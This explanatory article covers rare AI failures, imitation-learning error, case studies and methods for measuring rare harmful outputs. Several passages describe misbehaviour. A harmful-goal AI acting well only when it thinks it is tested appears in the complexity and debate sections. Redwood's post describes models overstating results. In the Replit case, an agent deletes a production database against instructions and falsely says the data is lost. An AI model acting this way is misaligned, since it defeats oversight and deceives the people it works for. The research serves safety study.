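The middle columns help separate consistent failures from scattered ones. Over four tries per question, GPT-6.2 Astra gets 2.1% of questions wrong every time and only 0.4% wrong some of the time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures are 16.4% and 31.0%. The best model's few remaining failures are mostly repeatable, while the weakest model's are more often scattered. This resembles the finding that larger Qwen3 models make more consistent errors on easy questions, although the models compared here differ in much more than size. Kelly and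 colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall in the family score, averaged over all 18 models, to questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half to questions it failed on only some.

These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a panel had failed. A few of the failures were also not wrong answers. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of its tries, which lowered its family score by 4.4 percentage points.

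Even the repeatable failures are hard to anticipate. In most of the families where one of the top 12 models made any mistake, it failed on just one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. A model that lacked a skill, such as counting objects, would tend to fail all four. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score was 80.5%, close to the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four questions were independent.

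However, different models often failed on the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, with 78 wrong tries out of 108. The other three variants had 11 wrong tries in total. The researchers had checked that all the questions in the family used the same logic and had unambiguous answers. Something about that variant evidently misled most of the models, even though people would see little difference between it and the others.

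About 8% of the wrong answers resemble omissions, in that the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that had changed. About 73% were visual perception errors, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects. Another AI model assigned these causes, so the percentages are approximate, but a second model agreed on 84% of cases.

More reasoning reduced some kinds of failure much more than others. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort. On visual tasks, it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

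### The argument from complexity

Six tries per question are too few to reliably reveal a failure that occurs once in a million. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a theoretical reason to expect that the rarest and worst failures, such as an engineering assistant designing a doomsday device, would follow a pattern.

The argument starts from the claim that catastrophic actions are too complex for an AI system to take by chance, so a harmless system would almost never take one. A system with harmful goals might behave well whenever it believes it is being tested, but it would probably sometimes mistake a test for real use and act on those goals. Its rate of catastrophic actions might be tiny, but would still be far higher than a harmless system's. A measurable rate would therefore suggest that the system deliberately chooses catastrophic actions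 under some condition.

Suppose a catastrophe requires ten particular steps, and a harmless system takes each one by accident with a probability of 1 in 1,000, independently of the others. The chance that it takes all ten is 10⁻³⁰. Now suppose instead that one input in a million makes a system pursue the catastrophe as a goal and carry out every step. The chance is then 10⁻⁶, which is 10²⁴ times higher, because all ten steps have a common cause.

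This reasoning does not apply to harms that take only one step. The delivery vehicle can kill someone with one stray swerve, and a software agent can delete a database with one command. The reasoning is also weaker when an accidental step makes the next harmful step more likely, because the steps are then not independent and their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. It is strongest for plans that require many coordinated choices, but the industrial accidents that Hägele and colleagues predict don't require a plan.

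High error-incoherence does not rule out a deliberate rare action either. Suppose a model responds correctly to an input 99% of the time and carries out the same harmful plan the other 1%. Using squared distance, its error is 0.01 × 2, or 0.02, and its bias² is 0.01² + 0.01², or 0.0002. Error-incoherence is therefore 99%, even though every failure is identical and may serve a goal. Researchers would have to look at what the failures have in common to distinguish this case from random mistakes.

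### Models that behave well on nearly all inputs

*Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026) presents a debate from November 2026 about how much such rare failures matter. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. RohanS, whose full name is Rohan Subramani, put forward three claims:

1. On the vast majority of inputs they meet in practice, current AI systems try to strike a reasonable balance between what their developers and their users intend.
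2. This will remain true up to the first superintelligent systems.
3. Even if people only ever build such systems, misbehaviour on the tiny minority of other inputs creates an existential risk of more than 10%.

RohanS gave the first claim a probability of about 90%, and the second about 80% if the first is true, so the probability that both are true is about 72%. RohanS also believed the third claim, but saw a 20% chance of changing their mind about it within six months.

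The third claim depends on which few inputs the system misbehaves on. Suppose a system handles a billion inputs, of which 1,000 give it a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, and it misbehaves on one input in a million. If the misbehaviour is random, the expected number of failures among the 1,000 dangerous inputs is 0.001. If the system misbehaves on exactly the dangerous inputs, it fails on all 1,000, even though its overall failure rate is the same.

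Misbehaviour could be concentrated in this way because dangerous inputs differ from ordinary ones. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, defines dangerous inputs as situations in which an AI system could successfully go rogue. Developers cannot safely test a system on these inputs, so they have to rely on its good behaviour carrying over from safe ones. A system that behaves well only when it would be caught misbehaving might pass every safe test. Carlsmith therefore argues that developers must make sure a system is not faking good behaviour, and must study in depth how its behaviour carries over from one kind of safe input to another.

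Owen Cotton-Barratt, who took part in the exchange, rejected the third claim. Cotton-Barratt thought most of the risk comes from AI systems that consistently have large-scale unintended goals. Rare bad goals still matter because they make consistently misaligned systems considerably more likely. For instance, a system that usually behaves well might, in a rare lapse, help to train a successor with harmful goals. Cotton-Barratt suggested asking whether rare misalignment more than doubles the chance of ending up with consistently misaligned systems, in which case it would account for more than half of the risk, and tentatively answered that it does not.

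Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, questioned the first claim by asking whether it would also hold for human slaves. Enslaved people might do what was demanded of them nearly all the time without sharing their owners' goals. Read this way, the comparison suggests that good behaviour on most inputs is weak evidence of what a system would do given the chance to act differently.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disputes the first claim based on everyday experience. It describes current systems that exaggerate their achievements, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. These failures occur mostly on large or difficult tasks, so they could be common there and still affect only a small share of all inputs. They also tend to make the work look better than it is, while random mistakes would not consistently favor one direction.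 However, the evidence is one person's impression and includes no failure rate.

### What repetition and voting can fix

Repeating a decision and combining the results reduces random failures. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer each science question 320 times and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the group size, and the bias did not change. For the model that chooses A 40% of the time and each other option 20%, averaging groups of four would reduce the variance from 0.72 to 0.18 but leave bias² at 0.48.

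The delivery vehicle could use a similar method. Suppose it draws three actions at each decision and swerves only if at least two of them are the same swerve. On an empty pavement, each of the two possible swerves has a probability of 0.0002, so the chance of a needless swerve falls from 0.0004 to about 2 × 3 × 0.0002², or 0.00000024. At ten decisions a second, the vehicle would swerve needlessly about once every five days of driving instead of once every four minutes.

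Voting does not help when the policy is wrong, and it can make errors more likely. If a car door opens and the policy gives the needed swerve a probability of only 0.7%, a majority vote among three samples reduces the chance of swerving to about 0.015%. A model that chooses the correct answer A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time is right in only about 15% of majority votes among 25 tries. With more tries, voting approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely action even when a less likely one is correct.

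Combining different models can correct a mistake that only one of them makes. But when 15 of 18 models fail on the same question, as Kelly and colleagues found, a vote among them is likely to fail too. To correct a failure that follows a pattern, engineers have to find the condition that triggers it and change the training or the system. If puddles trigger the swerves, for example, they might add recordings of puddles to the training data.

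Even when failures are random, voting helps only if it happens before the system acts. Having a language model answer a science question 32 times carries little risk, but a vehicle cannot drive through the same junction 32 times and keep the average result. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about AI agents, whose real-world actions often can't be undone.

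## What happens after an unusual action has been taken?

Suppose the delivery vehicle swerves left on an empty pavement because its policy happened to sample that action. A moment later it is in the road, with the kerb on its right and a bus ahead. The operators who supplied the training data never drove there, so none of the 100,000 recorded decisions shows what to do next. The policy still picks an action ten times a second, but its choices are less reliable than they were on the pavement.

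A policy's action helps determine the next situation it faces. In many other machine-learning systems, an error doesn't affect the next input, so a program that misreads one X-ray doesn't change the next patient's X-ray. The policy's training data came from situations that the demonstrators got into, and once the policy does something they would not have done, its situations no longer match that data. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift, and the build-up of errors that follows it compounding error. Failing to act can start this process as easily as a stray swerve. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a failure may leave a robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue.

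### The worst case

Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the policy picks a different action from the demonstrators with average probability ε in the situations the demonstrators encountered. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the policy's expected total cost then exceeds the demonstrators' by at most T²ε.

For the delivery vehicle, 100 steps take ten seconds. At an error rate of 0.001, the extra penalty over those steps would be 100 × 0.001, or 0.1, if each mistake added one unit and had no after-effects. The bound allows up to 100² × 0.001, or 10.

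An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean that the policy errs 10% of the time on the first step and never on the others. If the vehicle cannot recover from that error, it loses all 100 units on one trip in ten, so its average loss is 10 units per trip. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps, many come late, when less of the trip remains, so the average loss is about 4.9 units.

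Doubling the trip to 200 steps doubles the loss to 0.2 if errors don't build up, but quadruples the bound to 40. The loss can't exceed one unit per step, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the limit as T or T²ε, whichever is smaller. At an error rate ε of 0.001, the two are equal at 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. For any longer trip, the bound doesn't rule out failure at every step.

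Errors can build up even when a second mistake cancels the first. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If there are only two possible items, one error can make every later prediction wrong until another error makes the predictions right again. With the same numbers as before, the program makes 4.7 mistakes on average.

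The average also hides how much trips vary, since nine in ten may go perfectly while the tenth fails completely. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) reports a milder version of this in simulated robots. Across 250 runs, imitators of a walking or hopping expert often had a larger share of very bad runs than the expert did. These imitators had practised in the simulator with a method meant to avoid compounding error, so their worst runs may have had another cause.

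### When the bound is too pessimistic

The quadratic bound allows for one mistake ruining the rest of the task, but many mistakes are easy to correct. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell show that the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If an operator could always get the vehicle back on course at a cost of 5 units, the bound would be 5 × 100 × 0.001, or 0.5.

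This smaller limit holds only if ε is the error rate in situations the policy itself gets into. A policy trained only on good driving may have a much higher error rate in those situations than on the demonstrators' route. If the swerve ends in a collision with the bus, u is as large as the rest of the trip.

Training can also make the first mistake less likely. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied how many demonstrations a policy needs as tasks get longer. Earlier analysis suggested that the number grows with the square of the number of steps. They prove that it grows only in proportion to the number of steps under these conditions:

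- Training minimizes the average of −log π(a|s), as it does for the delivery vehicle.
- One network handles every step, and it is capable of representing the demonstrator's policy.
- The demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation.

Under these conditions, enough demonstrations limit the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run, however long the run is. One departure can still lose the score for the whole run, so the shortfall grows with the run's length, T, but not with T². In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the policy's shortfall, measured as a share of the possible score, did not grow with the length of the task. When the demonstrator's choices vary, the shortfall can again grow with T². The guarantee also applies only to the average over runs, so the policy can still fail in the few that need a swerve.

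### When it is too optimistic

In the bound, each action is either right or wrong. This works for a vehicle with four actions, but a network that outputs a steering angle almost never matches the operator's angle exactly. Its error rate would be close to 1, so the bound would be useless. Researchers instead measure how far the network's angle is from the operator's.

Errors measured this way can grow exponentially. If a deviation grew by 10% at each step, one millimetre would become about 14 metres after 100 steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that exponential growth can occur even if disturbances to the system die out by themselves and the demonstrator acts smoothly and consistently.

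The proof uses two systems that respond differently to the same controls. The demonstrations are not enough to determine which system the learner is in, and a correction that steadies one makes deviations grow in the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, because disturbances fade, but it would not imitate the demonstrator.

The result applies to policies that map each situation smoothly to one action, with at most some fixed random noise. Diffusion policies fall outside this class and did better than a single-output network in the researchers' simulations. Action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at a time and carries them out before observing the situation again, improved the results further. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also limit the growth of error. But if the system is unstable on its own, no method that learns only from recorded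 demonstrations can rule out exponential growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also states that compounding error appears milder when actions are discrete.

### Learning from corrections

The classic remedy is to collect training data in the situations that the policy gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

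1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action was right in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the policy, and repeat from step 2.

In a racing game where the kart could fall off the track, a policy trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 corrected decisions in each, the kart never fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a policy trained only on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from some distance away and the data contained no examples of what to do right next to one.

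The original method is laborious because the expert has to keep labelling situations as the policy visits them. *VR-DAgger* (2026) describes newer versions in which a human or an automatic estimate of risk determines when the expert should step in. In *DeMaVLA*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a human operator in this way to train a two-armed robot to fold clothes. The operator watched the robot, took full control when it got into difficulty, guided it back to a workable position and then returned control. Only the operator's actions during these interventions became new training data.

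The finished robot successfully folded shirts, skirts, trousers and towels in 92.5% of trials, compared with 76.3% for another model. The two also differed in design and earlier training, so the comparison does not show how much the corrections contributed. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that human takeovers tend to work well in practice, but that a long one may take the robot far from the situations its policy would reach.

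Park, Rasyad and colleagues (2026), in *DreamVLA*, provide a better-controlled test, using a simulated humanoid robot. Their expert was another program, which had access to the exact positions of objects. When the learner failed, they returned the simulation to a random moment in the failed attempt and let the expert take over. If the expert succeeded, they added its recovery to the training data. They also trained a policy on the same total number of demonstrations without any recoveries. Each success rate comes from 100 attempts:

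| Training data | Pick up object | Open drawer | Press button | Walk, then pick up object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ordinary demonstrations | 0% | 51% | 59% | 0% |
| 800 ordinary demonstrations | 0% | 54% | 57% | 0% |
| 200 ordinary demonstrations and 600 recoveries | 54% | 60% | 69% | 18% |

Quadrupling the ordinary demonstrations made almost no difference, but with the recoveries the learner could do two tasks it previously could not. The gain on the drawer task is small enough to be chance. The learner remained well below the expert, which succeeded in 89% of attempts at picking up the object and 76% at walking first.

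These gains seem to conflict with theory. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, interactive correction cannot beat ordinary imitation trained with the log loss, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* reaches a similar conclusion about the worst case. But the humanoid's tasks need not resemble the worst case. Foster and colleagues accept that correction may help in practice and suggest that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

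DAgger also corrects only the failures that occur while someone is collecting data. The delivery vehicle's policy swerves needlessly about four times in 10,000 decisions, so an hour of supervised driving would produce about 14 swerves to correct. A failure that occurs once in ten million decisions would appear about once every 278 hours.

### Language models that see their own errors

A language model's earlier answers become part of the text it works from, so its mistakes can affect later answers. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with simple arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even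 if that total was already wrong.

The best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was almost always right on the first turn, but more than half of its runs contained a mistake within 15 turns. Its accuracy must have fallen as the task went on, because at a constant 99% accuracy per turn, about half of its runs would have reached turn 69 without a mistake.

This could have happened simply because the text was getting longer. To test this, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with sets containing a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong ones rose. Increasing model size reduced the effect of length but not the effect of errors. Some models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct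 history, but became less accurate as the researchers added mistakes.

Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were about as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. Alternatively, earlier turns may influence these models less because the software removes their old reasoning from the text. Removing earlier turns also helped the ordinary models, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

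The task is artificial, with a fixed plan and one right answer at each turn, although the researchers also found the effect in more realistic tests of language-model agents. The effect also depends on how hard each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that a written counter, which only ever went up by 1, stayed accurate where the running total had failed. The paper also cites 2025 work by Laban and colleagues, in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover.

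### AlphaGo's fourth game

Someone other than the system can also take the unusual action. In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one, as the company's head, Demis Hassabis, reported in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). AlphaGo lost the fourth game after Lee's move 78, a "wedge" between its stones.

Google DeepMind describes AlphaGo as having a policy network that selects moves and a value network that predicts the winner. A search program used both to explore possible continuations. The best-known figure for move 78 is second-hand. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Uberdude, a strong amateur player, recalls an interview in which Hassabis put the chance of Lee playing there at less than 1 in 10,000. Uberdude assumes that this figure came from the policy network and that the search had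 therefore hardly examined the move. If a search divided 100,000 simulated continuations strictly in proportion to each move's probability, fewer than ten would start with such a move.

Most moves that strong players almost never make are bad, so the low probability was not necessarily a mistake. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo went wrong just after the wedge, at move 79, when its value network estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate plunged only at move 87, and by then AlphaGo had made four moves since the wedge. AlphaGo never recovered and eventually resigned.

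This was closest to an omission, since AlphaGo needed an unusual reply and did not find it. The fault was mainly in the learned networks. The search was meant to catch their mistakes, but it relied on them to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the results. Unfamiliar positions may have made AlphaGo's later moves worse, but the record does not establish this, because a player in a lost position can lose even with good moves. In June 2016, Aja Huang of the AlphaGo team said they had fixed the weakness and that AlphaGo would now keep its advantage after move 78.

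### The Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

In a November 2023 recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Cruise said the car moved a second time because its collision-detection system had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The system therefore directed the car to move out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the car had failed to track the pedestrian's position accurately. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs from the impact until the final stop,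 but the software did not classify or track them, so it did not infer that a person was underneath the car.

This failure combined omission and commission, as swerving does when a car needs to stop. Instead of staying still, the car pulled over, a safety response designed to replace normal driving after a crash. That would have been reasonable after a minor bump. Errors in perception, which relies heavily on learned networks, contributed. But the larger fault was in the surrounding design, which allowed the car to drive off after hitting a pedestrian without establishing where that person was.

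Cruise changed the software on 950 vehicles. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that deleted the application's production database, which held live data. Lemkin published screenshots of the exchange, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

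When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" after database queries came back empty, and that the data could not be restored. Lemkin then restored the data with Replit's rollback function, so at least the second claim was false. The claim of panic rests only on the agent's own account, and a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what led to the command.

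The deletion was an error of commission, because the agent should have left the database alone. The agent's learned model chose a destructive command despite a clear instruction, then gave Lemkin false information that could have stopped him from recovering the data. The surrounding design made the first mistake serious, because Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the conversation and nothing in the software prevented the agent from changing live data. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change code.

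## How can a failure too rare to appear in tests be measured?

Suppose the delivery vehicle makes a dangerous mistake once in a million decisions on average. A million decisions take about 28 hours of driving. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in that time is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or 63%. So 37% of such periods contain no mistakes, while 26% contain two or more. A fleet of 100 vehicles would make a mistake about every 17 minutes on average.

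A mistake that occurs once in a million decisions has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 decisions, and about a 10% chance in a test of 100,000. Engineers usually see far fewer than a million decisions before release. The gap between testing and use is even wider for language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day.

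### The rule of three

If a system fails each test with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n tests without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A vehicle that passes 1,000 tests could still fail 0.3% of the time, or 3,000 times in a million. The true rate may be much lower, but 1,000 tests are too few to show that. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails.

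The rule holds only if the tests are independent, so three million successive decisions by the vehicle, many of them about the same scene, would not be enough. Random tests also reveal little about rarely taken actions. Only one in 1,000 of the vehicle's recorded decisions called for stopping or swerving, so 1,000 random tests contain about one emergency. To show that the vehicle mishandles fewer than 1% of emergencies, the engineers need 300 emergencies handled without a failure, which would take about 300,000 random decisions.

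Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Developers would change the software many times in that time, and each change would make the earlier miles less relevant.

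Cruise expected one kind of crash once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the same arithmetic, a developer would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing one.

### Importance sampling

Engineers need fewer tests if they know roughly where the failures are. Suppose scenes with wet ground and low sun make up 0.1% of the delivery vehicle's driving, and the vehicle fails in 1% of those scenes and in no others. Its overall failure rate is then 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The engineers know how common the scenes are but not how often the vehicle fails in them. If they run 1,000 simulated tests that match ordinary driving, they can expect only 0.01 failures. If they run all 1,000 tests in wet scenes with low sun, they can expect 10.

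Instead, the engineers make half of the 1,000 tests wet, low-sun scenes, and can then expect 5 failures. A failure rate of 5 in 1,000 would be 500 times too high, because the tests contain 500 times as many of these scenes as ordinary driving does. The engineers therefore count each failure as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002 of a failure. This gives the correct rate of 5 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 100,000. They would need 500,000 tests drawn from ordinary driving to expect 5 failures.

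This method is called importance sampling. In general, engineers draw n tests from an altered distribution q instead of the ordinary distribution p, and estimate the failure rate as

(1/n) Σ c(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where c(xᵢ) is 1 if test xᵢ ends in failure and 0 if it does not. The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every failure that p can. But a poor match between the two distributions makes it unreliable, which is how the study of sedative doses ended up with an effective sample of 3.33 patients.

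A poor match can also hide failures. Suppose the vehicle also fails in one in 100,000 of its other scenes, which doubles its true failure rate to about one in 50,000. The 500 tests of other scenes have only a 0.5% chance of including such a failure. If they include none, the estimate stays near one in 100,000, half the true rate. A single failure would count as almost two, because those scenes are about half as common in the tests as in ordinary driving. The estimate would then jump to about one in 500, which is 100 times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average over many repetitions, but nearly all of them are too low.

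### Learning where to look

Engineers often don't know which situations are dangerous. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a network to predict which ones were dangerous for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot. The car failed if it hit a wall, and the humanoid failed if it fell while trying to stand.

The finished systems failed too rarely to provide enough examples for training the predictor. The typical humanoid, after roughly 300,000 episodes of training, fell once in 110,000 episodes. The researchers trained the predictor on failures from earlier in training, when the systems failed more often. Their program then searched for a failure in the finished system by drawing many random starting conditions and testing the one that the predictor rated most dangerous. It repeated this until the system failed.

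They also used the predictor to estimate failure rates by importance sampling. The program chose starting conditions with probability proportional to how common they are times the square root of their predicted chance of failure, which gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are correct. For example, it tested a condition with a 1% predicted chance of failure 10 times as often as an equally common one with a 0.01% chance.

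| Goal | Episodes with random testing | Episodes with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure: car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure: humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate: car | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the failure rate: humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five trained systems. The last two show how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. The predictor typically reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of 198 for the car and 3,100 for the humanoid, but it reduced the number needed to estimate the failure rate by factors of only about 14 and 34. Finding a failure takes just one dangerous condition, whereas a good estimate has to cover all the conditions that contribute much to the failure rate.

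Random testing was also a poor way to choose between systems. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes in total, 36 versions had never fallen, so the tests could not rank those versions. Using the predictor, the researchers picked a version more than three times as robust as the typical choice from random testing.

The method assumes that earlier versions fail in ways related to how the finished system fails. It could miss a failure that only a more capable system can produce, because the training data would contain nothing like it. Retesting a finished system on known failures can also miss others. When the researchers restarted the finished systems from the exact conditions that had caused failures in training, one of the five humanoids handled all of those conditions but still fell from other starting positions.

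### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, in simulated encounters. In 2018 Mark Koren and colleagues applied it to a simulated self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

In the car test, a second program, the adversary, controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. At each step, its reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, so less probable disturbances earn less reward. If there is no collision, the adversary receives a large penalty and a further one that grows with the distance between the car and the pedestrian. The distance penalty guides the search before the adversary has found any failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying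 probabilities, so the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a collision earns the highest total reward.

Suppose one collision requires three disturbances, each with a probability of one in 100, so the sequence has a probability of one in a million. A second collision requires one disturbance with a probability of one in 10,000 and two ordinary steps with a probability of 0.9 each, so its sequence has a probability of about one in 12,000. The adversary selects the second collision because it is more likely, and the engineers know to fix that failure first.

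However, the probability of the most likely failure is not the overall failure rate. If the car could also collide in 1,000 other ways, each with a probability of one in a million, those would add up to one in 1,000. The search also covers only the disturbances that engineers put into the simulator, and it relies on the probabilities they assigned. A search that varies only pedestrians and sensor errors will not reveal that the car skids on wet leaves.

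Jones and colleagues describe similar problems with searching a language model's inputs for failures. The search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and it can miss common ones by exploring the wrong kind of input or getting stuck before it finds the worst case.

### Rare answers to the same question

A language model that samples its output can also respond safely to a question thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks for evading safety training. They compared a single answer from greedy decoding with 10,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1:

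| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful answer: 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Drawing 10,000 samples for every request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered a copy of each model to give harmful answers more often and sampled from the copy. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

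For example, suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer with a probability of one in 10,000, and the copy gives it with a probability of one in 10. The copy will produce the answer about 50 times in 500 samples, and each occurrence gets a weight of 0.001, the ratio of the two probabilities. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. The original model would produce the answer only once in 10,000 samples on average. The copy must also stay similar to the original, because harmful answers that the original would almost never give have weights close to zero and contribute little to the estimate.

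The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The evidence is weakest for the rarest answers, because the researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request. A harmful answer with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in any of those samples. The main comparison also excluded requests for which ordinary sampling had produced no harmful answer. For one request, the method estimated a probability of five in a trillion, which ordinary sampling could not realistically check.

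A low probability for one wording may not hold for another. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For a request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rewording. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates tends to pick overestimates, but in ordinary sampling, the rewordings with the highest estimates did take fewer samples to produce a harmful answer.

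The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. It also relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful, so the estimate leaves out any harm the judge misses. The researchers tested only single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering.

### Forecasting from the highest scores

Jones and colleagues forecast the behaviour of a model on many thousands of queries from its behaviour on a few hundred. They start with the elicitation probability, the chance that one fixed input produces a given behaviour when the software samples the model's output. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.1% would probably look safe in a single test, but it is more dangerous than one with a probability of 0.0001%. The method has four steps:

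1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of each query in a test set.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points, and extend it to rarer queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values follow one of three standard patterns. The researchers assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, in which the points in step 3 lie close to a straight line at the high end.

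If they do, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. With logarithms to base 10, −log p falls from 4 to 3, so the factor is 0.75. The forecast then continues as follows:

| Number of queries | −log p of the worst query | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
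|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances, and used sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 to forecast the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

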